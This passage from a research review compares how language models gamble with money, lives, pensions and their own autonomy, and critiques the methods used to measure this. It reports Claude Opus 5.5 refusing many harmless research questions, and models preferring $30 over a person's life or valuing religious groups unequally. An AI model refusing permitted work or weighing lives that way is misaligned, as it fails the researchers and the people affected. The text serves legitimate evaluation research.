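| Trade route dispute | 82% | 88% |

The share of safe choices runs from 40% to 89% in the gain column and from 8% to 88% in the loss column, whereas each column would be roughly constant if only the numbers mattered. In the career scenario, all five models took fewer risks in the loss version, which reverses the usual human pattern. None of the models chose the riskiest merger strategy in either version, but they chose the equivalent gamble in 86% of answers for the losing championship game.

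Calculating expected values didn't prevent this. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated them correctly about 85% of the time, but its choices still differed between the gain and loss versions. After calculating that all three options had equal expected values, it chose in one answer to deploy forces as a deterrent and in another to negotiate, because negotiation carried less danger.

But the stories change more than how the numbers are labelled. In the gain version of the championship, the game is tied with two minutes left, so even a small guaranteed lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and the best available outcome is worth 2 points, so a cautious strategy protects very little. A coach who cared only about winning would have reason to choose differently in the two games. The military options have a similar problem because a failed attack could lead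 to deaths and broken alliances that the points don't include. These results are good evidence that models respond to the setting, but weaker evidence that they change their attitude to risk.

Translating the gain version of the border dispute into French reduced the share of safe choices from 68% to 40%, although the good and the numbers were the same. This drop is larger than the difference between the border dispute and the maritime crisis in English.

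Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice in symbols, without a story. When the models could say they had no preference, o3 did so in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose, both took the sure option in every valid answer, for gains and losses alike. The difference between gains and losses disappeared, which fits the idea that the story caused it. But in its published answers, o3 treats value as proportional to points, and on that assumption indifference is the only correct answer. Putting the choice in symbols may therefore have implied risk neutrality as well as removing the story.

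As in the disease problem, all of Payne's options have the same expected value, so even a slight preference can decide the answer. A researcher needs a price list to measure how much expected value a model will give up.

### Thirteen vignettes against a numerical baseline

Mikaelson and colleagues used price lists in the vignettes mentioned earlier, each of which offers a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Six are about people or the environment:

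| Setting | What the numbers count | Better outcome | Worse outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for a fatal disease | Years of life after diagnosis | 15 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Teachers' pension fund | Yearly return | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Farming in a drought | Tonnes of grain per hectare | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Subway extension | Years until completion | 3 | 12 | 7.5 |
| School curriculum | Average test score | 82 | 58 | 70 |
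| Restoring an ecosystem | Biodiversity index | 85 | 35 | 60 |

The other seven ask the model to decide, as an AI system, about its own computing speed, energy, data, tools, user ratings, number of users or freedom from human review. In the human review case, it chooses between two governance frameworks. One lets it make a fixed number of decisions alone. The other gives it a 50% chance of making 80 of every 100 decisions alone and a 50% chance that errors trigger a safety review, which reduces the number to 10.

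These gambles differ in size and spread as well as subject, so a model might be more cautious about test scores than about grain just because the numbers differ. To correct for this, the researchers used the plain dollar gambles mentioned earlier, which they call an anchor study, with average payoffs of $4, $20, $100 and $200 and four levels of spread for each. They used these 16 results to predict how the model would treat a plain gamble with the same average and spread as each vignette. They put every certainty equivalent on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), with 0.5 as the expected value, and subtracted the prediction from the result. A negative difference means the story made the model more cautious than the numbers alone would.

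Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 provides the strongest evidence for the view. Before any correction, it was strongly risk-averse (a risk premium below −20%) in six of the thirteen vignettes. After the correction, the story had made it more cautious in nine. Only seven of the thirteen concern AI, so at least two of the nine have human settings. The largest shift, −0.44, was in the vignette about human review. On that vignette's scale of 10 to 80 decisions in every hundred, this is a shift of about 31 decisions, enough to make Opus accept almost any guaranteed amount above the minimum. In the vignette about the number of users, the shift was −0.31, or about 15 million users a month.

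Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated years of life and biodiversity much as they treated plain dollars, but all except Claude Sonnet 5 were more cautious with the pension fund. One would expect the opposite from a model that takes risks with money and is cautious with patients, although the medical vignette spreads its good and bad outcomes across many patients.

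Llama 4 Maverick changed in the opposite direction. It was cautious with bare gambles, and all 21 settings in the full set of tests moved it closer to risk neutrality. Its explanations suggest that it had been guessing at the risk preferences of an unspecified decision-maker and stopped once the story supplied one. Context therefore affected its choices, but the type of good hardly mattered, since grain, patients and computing speed all had roughly the same effect. Apart from Opus, only Kimi K3 showed effects that varied reliably between scenarios. No setting in these tests turned a generally cautious model into a risk-seeking one.

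Sun and colleagues found stable rankings that support a single level of caution for each model, but some of their results depended on the task. The models' ranking by how sharply they reacted to rising danger differed between piloting a drone, assessing patients and investing.

### Why Opus turned down the higher average

In the pension vignette, Opus often rejected the riskier fund even when the safe one returned only 5% or 6% a year. It usually acknowledged that the riskier fund had the higher expected return, then gave reasons why a manager of teachers' pensions should turn it down. The pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall would mean benefit cuts or higher contributions, while most of a surplus would do the teachers little good. The manager would also be making a single ten-year bet, with no later bets to even out the result, on behalf of people who had not agreed to it.

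The point about shortfalls, like Alice's need for exactly $50, is about diminishing marginal utility. But the points about a single bet and the teachers' consent could justify caution even if every extra dollar were equally useful.

A numerical example shows how much the first argument can explain. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $1.63 at 5%. In the risky fund it grows to either $3.11 or $1.22, an average of $2.16, which is equivalent to a sure return of 8.0% a year. A manager who cared only about average final wealth would therefore require a sure 8%, not 7%. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value, and it is 0 for this manager. At a coefficient of 1 the risky fund is worth a sure 6.9% a year, and at 3 it is worth 4.8%. A moderately cautious investor could thus accept a sure 5% because of the declining value of extra money alone.

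In another answer about the same 5% offer, Opus took the risky fund instead. It argued that 5% was also below what pension funds typically need, so accepting it would make the shortfall certain. It added that the risky fund would be worth 5.9% a year even to an investor with a coefficient of 10. That figure is correct for a single year's return, but it falls to about 2.8% over ten years of compounding, which would favour the safe fund. This mistake may have contributed to one of Opus's risk-neutral answers.

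In the vignette about human review, Opus argued that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake, since review catches errors that it might miss. It also treated possible errors in the looser framework as a sign that the framework was unreliable. If Opus doesn't see more autonomy as better, it has no reason to prefer an average of 45 independent decisions to a guaranteed 14, and choosing 14 is weak evidence of its attitude to risk. The researchers discard results in which a model takes the sure option at the bottom of the range, so Opus evidently wanted more than the minimum, but it may have seen little value in anything beyond that. Offering it a choice between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 45 would help to show whether it was avoiding risk or didn't value the extra decisions.

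Other models mostly treated the number as something to maximise. Offered a choice between a guaranteed 34 independent decisions and a gamble on 80 or 10, Gemini and GPT-5.6 took the gamble because its average, 45, was higher. On the pension fund, their cautious answers mentioned inflation, unpaid obligations and prudence, much as Opus's did. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a lot of specific investment advice. In some other vignettes, including the farming one, adding the sentence "your goal is to maximize X" caused most of the variation between versions of the prompt. This suggests that content affects choices partly by changing what a model takes its goal to be.

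It isn't clear why Opus weighs these considerations more heavily than its competitors do. It raised similar concerns in vignettes where it still took the gamble.

### Refusals by Opus 5.5

The next version, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about choosing for itself, even when the tokens at stake had no use. When choosing for a person, it refused 69% of the time, and less often once the tokens were worth money. It refused least often when choosing for another AI system. In the vignettes, it refused 70% of questions about AI and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the same prompts in about 18,000 attempts each.

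A refusal isn't a choice of the safe option and gives no certainty equivalent, so it doesn't show extreme caution about a good, although the researchers describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion. The refusals also depended heavily on the order of the options. Opus 5.5 refused the question about human review 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. It also refused up to a third of some sets of purely numerical gambles. The refusals came from a safety filter that returns no explanation, and the researchers think the wording probably triggered it. In a comparison between goods, refusals are missing data, and because they are more common for some subjects than others, the remaining answers may be unrepresentative.

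### Larger sums make several models more cautious

The size of the stakes could also explain a difference between dollars and lives. Mikaelson and colleagues varied their dollar gambles from $10 to $10 million while keeping the outcomes 50% above and below the average. As the stakes rose, the risk premiums of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 went from about −5% to about −15%, Sonnet 5's from −10% to −24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from neutral to about −8%. Llama 4 Maverick and the small model Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral at all stakes.

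Llama's result shows how much the format can matter. In the anchor study, it valued a coin flip between $400 and nothing at only about $123. The experiment on larger sums used a narrower gamble, but its prompt also stated the expected value and asked for reasoning before the choice. These prompt changes may well have made Llama more risk-neutral.

At least two things could explain why the other four models became more cautious as the stakes rose. They may have learned this from human writing, since people also tend to become more risk-averse as the sums increase. Or later training may have made them more careful when a decision has serious consequences. The stakes in a question about lives can be far outside the range tested in the experiment. If a model valued each life at $10 million, the sure program in the disease problem would be worth $2 billion, 200 times the largest average payoff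 in the experiment.

The anchor study doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for the size of the number in the prompt rather than the size of the stake. It compares a 7% return on a pension fund with a gamble worth about $7, though the fund may hold billions of dollars. It also treats 8.5 more years of life for every patient with a disease as if it were $8.50. Some of the caution in the vignettes could be a normal response to a larger stake.

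### Models are often more careful with other people's outcomes

The beneficiary is another complication. In most tests with money or tokens, the model is told to choose for itself. Lives and health nearly always belong to other people. Mikaelson and colleagues separated the beneficiary from the good by using the same gamble over 20 tokens or none and changing only who would receive the tokens. In the versions about a person or another AI, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five of the nine models responded to the change, with these certainty equivalents in tokens:

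| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five were most cautious for a person. Opus's risk premium was −9% with its own tokens and −20% with a person's. The extra caution could come from a sensible estimate of what people want, since most people are risk-averse, rather than from the model's own attitude. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B did not meaningfully distinguish between recipients.

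The researchers then gave the tokens a use but kept the gamble the same. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more GPU cores (processors for running AI) or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Opus lowered its certainty equivalent by 0.51 tokens when its own tokens bought GPU cores and by 1.06 when they controlled steering, but did not change reliably when a person's tokens became money. Gemini did not respond to either use of an AI's tokens, but became 0.67 tokens more cautious when a person's tokens became money. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the three uses.

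This is some of the cleanest evidence that content matters, because the payoffs, probabilities and most of the wording stayed the same, but the effects were fairly small. Opus's certainty equivalents in all eight token settings were within 0.04 of its numerical baseline on the scale from worst to best outcome, compared with the shift of 0.44 in the vignette about human review.

The effects of the beneficiary and the money also added up. Gemini was 0.39 tokens more cautious with a person's worthless tokens than with its own, and a further 0.67 more cautious when the person's tokens were worth money, for a total difference of 1.06. A comparison that changed both at once would show only the total.

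The same problem arises when a researcher compares a model's gambles with its own money to its gambles with other people's lives. Suppose Opus had a risk premium of −5% for a $10 gamble of its own and −30% for a program expected to save 200 people. Based on the token results, choosing for people instead of itself might account for 11 points of the 25-point difference. If each life counted as $10 million and the trend in dollar gambles continued to $2 billion, the larger stake would account for about 14 more. That would leave no difference to explain by a special attitude to lives. This is only a rough illustration, because the two experiments used gambles with different spreads and the trend may not continue beyond $10 million.

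These complications probably can't explain everything. GPT-5.6 was strongly risk-averse about the pension fund, but its answers in the token game were the same whoever benefited and whatever the tokens bought, so a change of beneficiary is unlikely to be the reason for its caution. The size of the fund may have contributed, though the model's risk premium was only about −8% with $10 million at stake. The subject of pensions probably caused at least part of the caution. This is a real effect of content on a current model, but it concerns money in a particular role, and the model showed no such effect for patients.

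### Closer comparisons of money with lives and health

Two studies from late 2026 put money and human welfare in the same experiment. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the same four chances of success in 240 decisions about health, finance, careers and legal rights. But they asked for recommendations and did not match the possible benefits and harms across these areas, so a model could reasonably give different advice about surgery and shares at the same odds.

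*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) came closer. It mainly studied gain and loss wording, but it used choices about 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment and 600 hectares of land. The sure option always keeps a third of the total. The gamble has a stated 1-in-3 chance of success for people and equipment, but a range of 10% to 50% for money and land. People can therefore be compared fairly with equipment, and money with land, but a difference between people and money could come from the vaguer odds for money.

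## The view that the answers reflect the question and not an attitude

On the sceptical view, a model's choices differ between goods because of features of the questions, and other wordings would have produced other differences. A model might take a sure $200 but gamble on saving 600 people without having a settled attitude to either money or lives. "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, while "$200" means exactly $200. An offer of free money might also look like a trick, unlike a rescue program. And a model that is forced to choose will give an answer even if it has no preference.

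Consistent answers don't refute this view. If a model misreads a prompt the same way every time, asking it 50 times measures the misreading precisely.

### From pairwise choices to a price for lives

The best-known dispute of this kind is about comparisons between sure outcomes, but the problem it exposed also applies to gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the results.

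They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the standardised difference is 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. The largest models had coherent rankings. In fewer than 1% of sampled triples did they prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

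To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number saved, N, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate is the number of people in one group whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person in the other. When both curves have the same slope a, the rate equals e to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, so small changes in the fitted utilities can change it greatly. With a = 0.5, a gap of 0.9 between the curves gives a rate of about 6 to 1, and half that gap gives about 2.5 to 1.

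These curves would also imply an attitude to risk. For a model that maximised the average of ln N, a coin flip between saving 100 people and saving 400 would be as good as saving 200 for certain, which is 20% below the expected value of 250. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, which gives some support to inferring risk attitudes from the curves. But if a model misunderstood the original comparisons, the error would carry over into the predicted risk premium.

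### Restating who would die

A critic on an online forum reran the published code and argued that GPT-4o might not be treating the options as alternative rescues. One option might be that 600 people in one religious group are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 500 people in another group are saved. A model could take these as two pieces of good news, because neither mentions anyone dying. The critic reworded the options so that each gave the fate of both groups, with 600 people saved and 500 others dying, or the reverse. The implied trade-off between two religious groups was 5.9 to 1 with the original wording and 1.4 to 1 with the new wording. Given the noise in the method, the critic doubted that 1.4 to 1 could be distinguished from equality.

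In another of the critic's examples, GPT-4o mini had to choose between receiving $30 and one person being saved from terminal illness. It had a 68% chance of choosing the money. When the critic asked for an explanation, the model called the $30 a tangible benefit and didn't mention that the person would die. Once the options stated that the person would die if the model took the money, it chose the rescue more than 99.9% of the time.

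The $30 result was also unstable. Under the original wording, swapping the options made the model choose the rescue almost every time. The paper's first author tried the same prompt and always got the rescue. When the critic tried again, the model's probabilities ranged from about 60% for the money in one run to about 90% for the rescue in another.

The first author replied that the prompt intentionally asks about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, so spelling out the deaths describes different states, and their utilities needn't be the same. The author added that several other phrasings gave very similar results, and that nearly all the dollar outcomes ranked at the bottom, so the $30 example had little bearing on the exchange rates for lives. Always answering "A" is one way for a model to express indifference, and pooling the two orders correctly records this as 50–50.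 The author reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

The author later argued that the comparisons between groups already made it clear that only one group would be saved. This seems inconsistent with the first part of the reply. If the original prompt already implied the deaths, naming them should have had little effect on the rate. If it didn't, the original rate wasn't the rate at which GPT-4o would sacrifice one group for another. Either way, 5.9 isn't a reliable exchange rate. The restated rate still favoured the same group, so the order of the fitted utilities may be more robust than their size.

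The gain wording of the Asian disease problem is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't mention the 400 people the sure program fails to save. A researcher comparing the problem with a gamble over $600 should state what happens to all 600 people. Otherwise, a difference in the model's choices could come from the missing information.

### When models can answer "no preference"

Forcing a choice can also create an apparent preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose that option every time. On a four-point scale without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

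Other researchers have found the same tendency in other models and on other topics. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options of "equal preference" and "depends", between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. A pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) offered selfish, generous and balanced options, and every model chose the balanced one every time. The researchers then switched to forced choices, which produced varied answers but removed the balanced option.

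A neutral answer can mislead as well. Training may have taught GPT-4o to profess equal regard for everyone, regardless of what its other choices imply. Mazeika and colleagues similarly point out that the model may deny a preference when asked outright. A better test would include "no preference" as a possible answer when one option saves 600 people and the other saves 500. A model that valued all lives equally would save the 600, so a neutral answer there would look more like avoidance.

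With gambles, forced choices distort the results most near the point of indifference. Suppose a model has no preference between a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people and any sure number from 180 to 220. If it always settles such ties by picking the first option, its certainty equivalent will be 180 when the sure option comes first and 220 when the gamble does. Averaging the two gives 200, which is risk-neutral. But if it settles ties by picking the option described as certain, its certainty equivalent will be 180 in both orders, a risk premium of −10%. A model that did this with lives but not with dollars would appear more cautious about lives.

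### Prospect theory fits some models badly

The numbers used to summarise a model's choices also depend on the wording. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of money gambles and asked about each pair 256 times. They used a version of prospect theory in which a gain x has the value x^σ and a loss of the same size has the value −λx^σ. A σ below 1 means the value curve flattens as amounts grow, and a λ above 1 means losses count for more than gains. A third number, γ, controls how probabilities turn into decision weights, and a γ of 1 leaves the probabilities undistorted.

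| Chooser | σ | λ | γ | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
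| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues required an average error of at most 0.20 and an R² of at least 0.10. The average error is the typical distance between the predicted and actual shares of safe choices, and R² measures how much better the theory predicts choices than random guessing does. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both tests, so we can infer little about their attitudes from the parameters fitted to their choices.

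A model can pass the tests and still have implausible parameters. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error, yet its λ of 0.01 would mean that it gave less weight to losing $100 than to gaining a cent. Wang and colleagues attribute such extreme values to irregular choices. Among the models that passed, σ was fairly similar, between 0.43 and 0.60, while λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.

The researchers then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. They chose 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", and estimated a probability for each expression by having each model choose between a prize with a numerical probability and the same prize with a verbal one. If a model was equally likely to choose either when the numerical probability was 68%, they assigned 68% to the expression. They then rewrote the original gambles using the closest pairs of expressions. For most models, σ changed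 little, but λ and γ changed much more. Mistral-7B was especially unstable, while Qwen2.5-32B changed less. The rewriting usually made the theory fit worse, though it reduced the error for Qwen2.5-14B.

Some of this shift may be a reasonable response to different odds. The researchers rescaled each pair of probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model understood two expressions as 40% and 80%, the analysis would treat them as 33% and 67%. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the open models and prohibited GPT-5 Mini and Gemini from calculating expected values, so the results may not hold for models that are free to calculate.

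The experiment used only money, but its result suggests that the way odds are stated could distort comparisons between goods. A dollar gamble usually gives the odds as percentages, whereas a realistic medical vignette might call a side effect "unlikely". A model could then seem to weigh losses differently in medicine only because the odds were given in words.

### Round sums and free money

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a personal assistant and decide whether the user should accept between €0.10 and €1,000 to wait for an appointment, walk further, go hungry or receive a painful shock. Models should be more willing to accept as the payment rises, and they mostly were. But some models rejected offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 even though they accepted slightly smaller ones. This was clearest for DeepSeek-V3 with waiting times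 and Llama 3.3 with hunger.

The cause isn't known. The prompt template gave every payment in euros and cents, so a round offer probably read "10 euros and 0 cents", and this might have contributed. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step before answering greatly reduced the problem. Cedro and colleagues report these jumps for payments but not for round numbers of minutes or kilometres. On a price list, a model that refused a sure $100 but accepted $99 would look erratic or unusually risk-seeking about dollars, but it would not show the same effect when the list counted patients.

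Every model also rejected or undervalued free money in at least one scenario. Some turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and models often called the offer suspicious when asked why. People also distrust offers that seem too good, so this may be sensible caution about scams. It would still distort a comparison between a sure payment and a sure rescue, because only the payment looks like a scam.

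Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Asking in the first person on the user's behalf lowered the price GPT-4o put on an hour's wait from €5.32 to €2.49, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from €0.20 to €1.19. In one case, a single extra or missing space changed Gemini's decision, even with its randomness set to zero. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

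### Whether models act on their stated preferences

Even a stable answer to a hypothetical question might not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the *Utility Engineering* method with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes, which were political policies and numbers of people or animals saved. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the models' stated preferences were coherent.

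The researchers then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. If the preferences motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, and even a promise to save 1,000 people produced no better work than no promise.

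The models were able to write better. Writing produced under a direct instruction to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons, and writing produced after telling a model it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" won 61.2%. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt that named no cause, so the models did respond to some consequences. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't make the preferred outcomes more effective.

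This is strong evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives, but preferences can affect behaviour in other ways. A conscientious translator might work equally hard for every client and still have firm views about where to donate. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a rescue program is more like giving donation advice than writing a better essay, so a model's answers about lives could still predict its recommendations.

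In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between self-description and risky choices inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. They measured behaviour with a card game and a balloon game, in which each further card or pump can increase the reward but risks a loss. For self-description, they used a personality questionnaire and a version of DOSPERT, the risk scale that Zeng and colleagues used.

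Patterns derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Patterns from direct instructions to take risks in a game often changed both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed cues such as references to larger quantities. By combining patterns, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

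These results further weaken the questionnaire evidence that models are bolder with money than with health. They also suggest that a model's apparent boldness can be quite specific to a task rather than reflect one general level of caution, because a pattern derived from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. However, the researchers measured behaviour by the probabilities of short answers, such as how many cards to turn over, so the study compares models' answers about themselves with their answers in a game, and neither has real consequences. The results may also not extend to much larger models.

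### Stable answers and simple arithmetic

The best evidence against this view is Mikaelson and colleagues' finding, from their token gamble, that several 2026 models barely respond to rewording. Most examples of instability come from older or smaller models, so they don't show that the newest ones are equally unstable.

But the rewordings in that test changed only the style of the prompt, whereas the critic of *Utility Engineering* added information about who would die. A model could misread a rescue program in the same way in every style, so stable answers across those versions would rule out sensitivity to style but not misreading. A gamble over tokens is also hard to misunderstand, and models may remember the standard answers to famous questions about lives, such as the Asian disease problem.

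Even if a model reads the question correctly, consistent answers across rewordings might show only that it can calculate. Two models could both follow expected value in the disease problem, one because it cares about the expected number of survivors and the other because it treats the prompt as a textbook exercise. Both would give the same answers however the question was worded, so more rewordings can't distinguish them.

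A case in which the higher average is plainly the worse choice could help show whether a model's answers reflect an attitude or only the question. Suppose a model chooses for Alice, who needs $50 for her bus ticket and has no other money, between a sure $50 and a coin flip between $110 and nothing. A model that cared about getting Alice onto the bus would take the sure $50, while one that was only doing the exercise would choose the coin flip, which has an expected value of $55. For lives, a researcher could put the choice inside a longer planning task in which the model has to work out the odds itself. If the model still chose the plan with the higher expected number of survivors, it would have a working rule for decisions about lives, which for most practical purposes is a risk-neutral attitude.

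Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the pattern extends beyond explicit arithmetic. They asked models about uncertain events, such as a party winning a presidential election, without giving probabilities. In larger models, the utility of an event was closer to the likelihood-weighted average utility of the ways it could happen. But the models were still choosing between "A" and "B", so this doesn't show that they would act the same way.

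The explanations make different predictions about a gap between dollars and lives:

| Explanation of the answers | Change of style | Consequences stated in full | Effect of changing dollars to lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | Answers shift | Answers may shift | Unpredictable |
| Consistent misreading | Answers stay the same | Answers shift | Any gap shrinks or disappears |
| Calculation of expected value | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | No gap |
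| An attitude specific to the good | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same | A lasting gap |

Stable departures from expected value are therefore more informative than stable agreement with it, because arithmetic alone can't produce them. GPT-5.6's caution about the teachers' pension fund may be one such departure. Even if the caution comes from standard investment advice, it would still affect what the model recommends to a pension manager. A comparable result for lives would need a gap that remained after the prompt stated everyone's fate and also appeared when the model had to carry out a plan.

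## Whether gain and loss wording matters more for lives than for money

The students who answered the original Asian disease problem had a framing gap of 50 percentage points. A language model that reacted the same way could look cautious when asked about lives saved and willing to gamble when asked about deaths.

Such a reaction could also distort comparisons between goods. Suppose a model takes the safe option 95% of the time for both lives and dollars under gain wording, but only 30% of the time for lives and 80% for dollars under loss wording. A researcher who asked only about gains would conclude that the type of good makes no difference, while one who asked only about losses would find a difference of 50 percentage points.

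### Early tests of the disease problem

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave GPT-3 versions of the disease problem with eight population sizes from 60 to 6,000 and eleven chances of success from 1/6 to 5/6. The two options were always equal on average. They also varied the order and labels of the options, for 704 prompts in all.

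| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | Gambled when told who would be saved | Gambled when told who would die | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 49 points |
| Exactly 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25 points |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9 points |

At chances below one half, which include the original 1 in 3, GPT-3's gap was almost the same as people's. But prospect theory explains the rest of the table poorly. With a square-root value curve and a 5-in-6 chance of saving 600 people, the sure rescue of 500 is worth √500 ≈ 22.4 and the gamble 5/6 × √600 ≈ 20.4, so a chooser should still prefer the sure rescue under gain wording, but GPT-3 mostly gambled. It may have followed a cruder rule, such as taking any gamble that would probably succeed. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people might do the same at high odds, which the 1981 experiment didn't test.

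Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, tried the problem on ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. In its first test, each chatbot chose one program under gain wording and the other under loss wording. When they retested Bard five months later, in August 2023, it gave consistent answers. They report only one choice per wording in each session, so Bard's change could easily be due to chance. Their prompts also told the chatbots to imagine being a human, which encourages them to imitate the human result.

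### Four goods in one experiment

Both of those experiments concerned only lives. In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand made it possible to compare different goods by using the four scenarios described earlier: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm that threatens municipal equipment and a wildfire in a protected forest. For each good, they wrote one version about what would be saved or preserved and another about what would be lost or, for people, how many would die.

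Six models made a total of 11,519 choices, including some on paraphrases of the scenarios. The main comparison leaves out the paraphrases and gives the four goods equal weight. In some runs the models saw only the scenario and answered with a letter. In others they could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who was affected. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points, with all four goods combined.

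| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people usually do. Almost all of the variation between models came from the loss versions. The models chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs under gain wording, but under loss wording the share ranged from 5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

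In the four scenarios that had paraphrases, rewording also changed some models' no-card gaps by as much as 50 points, even though the numbers and the gain or loss framing stayed the same.

The gaps were nearly always smaller with cards, but that is weak evidence that information makes models less sensitive to wording. Most of the extra details count against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble takes about two weeks longer to work and has unknown side effects. Such details can lead a model that would otherwise gamble under loss wording to play safe, which shrinks its gap even if it is just as sensitive to the words "lost" and "saved". The format also changed between the first two columns, from a single question to a two-step exchange. From two cards to four, where the format stayed the same, the gap fell for four models and grew for Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini.

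Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When the students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain decisions and 49% of loss decisions. But the students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, so we can't tell from their answers whether wording mattered more for one good than for another.

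### Deaths compared with other losses

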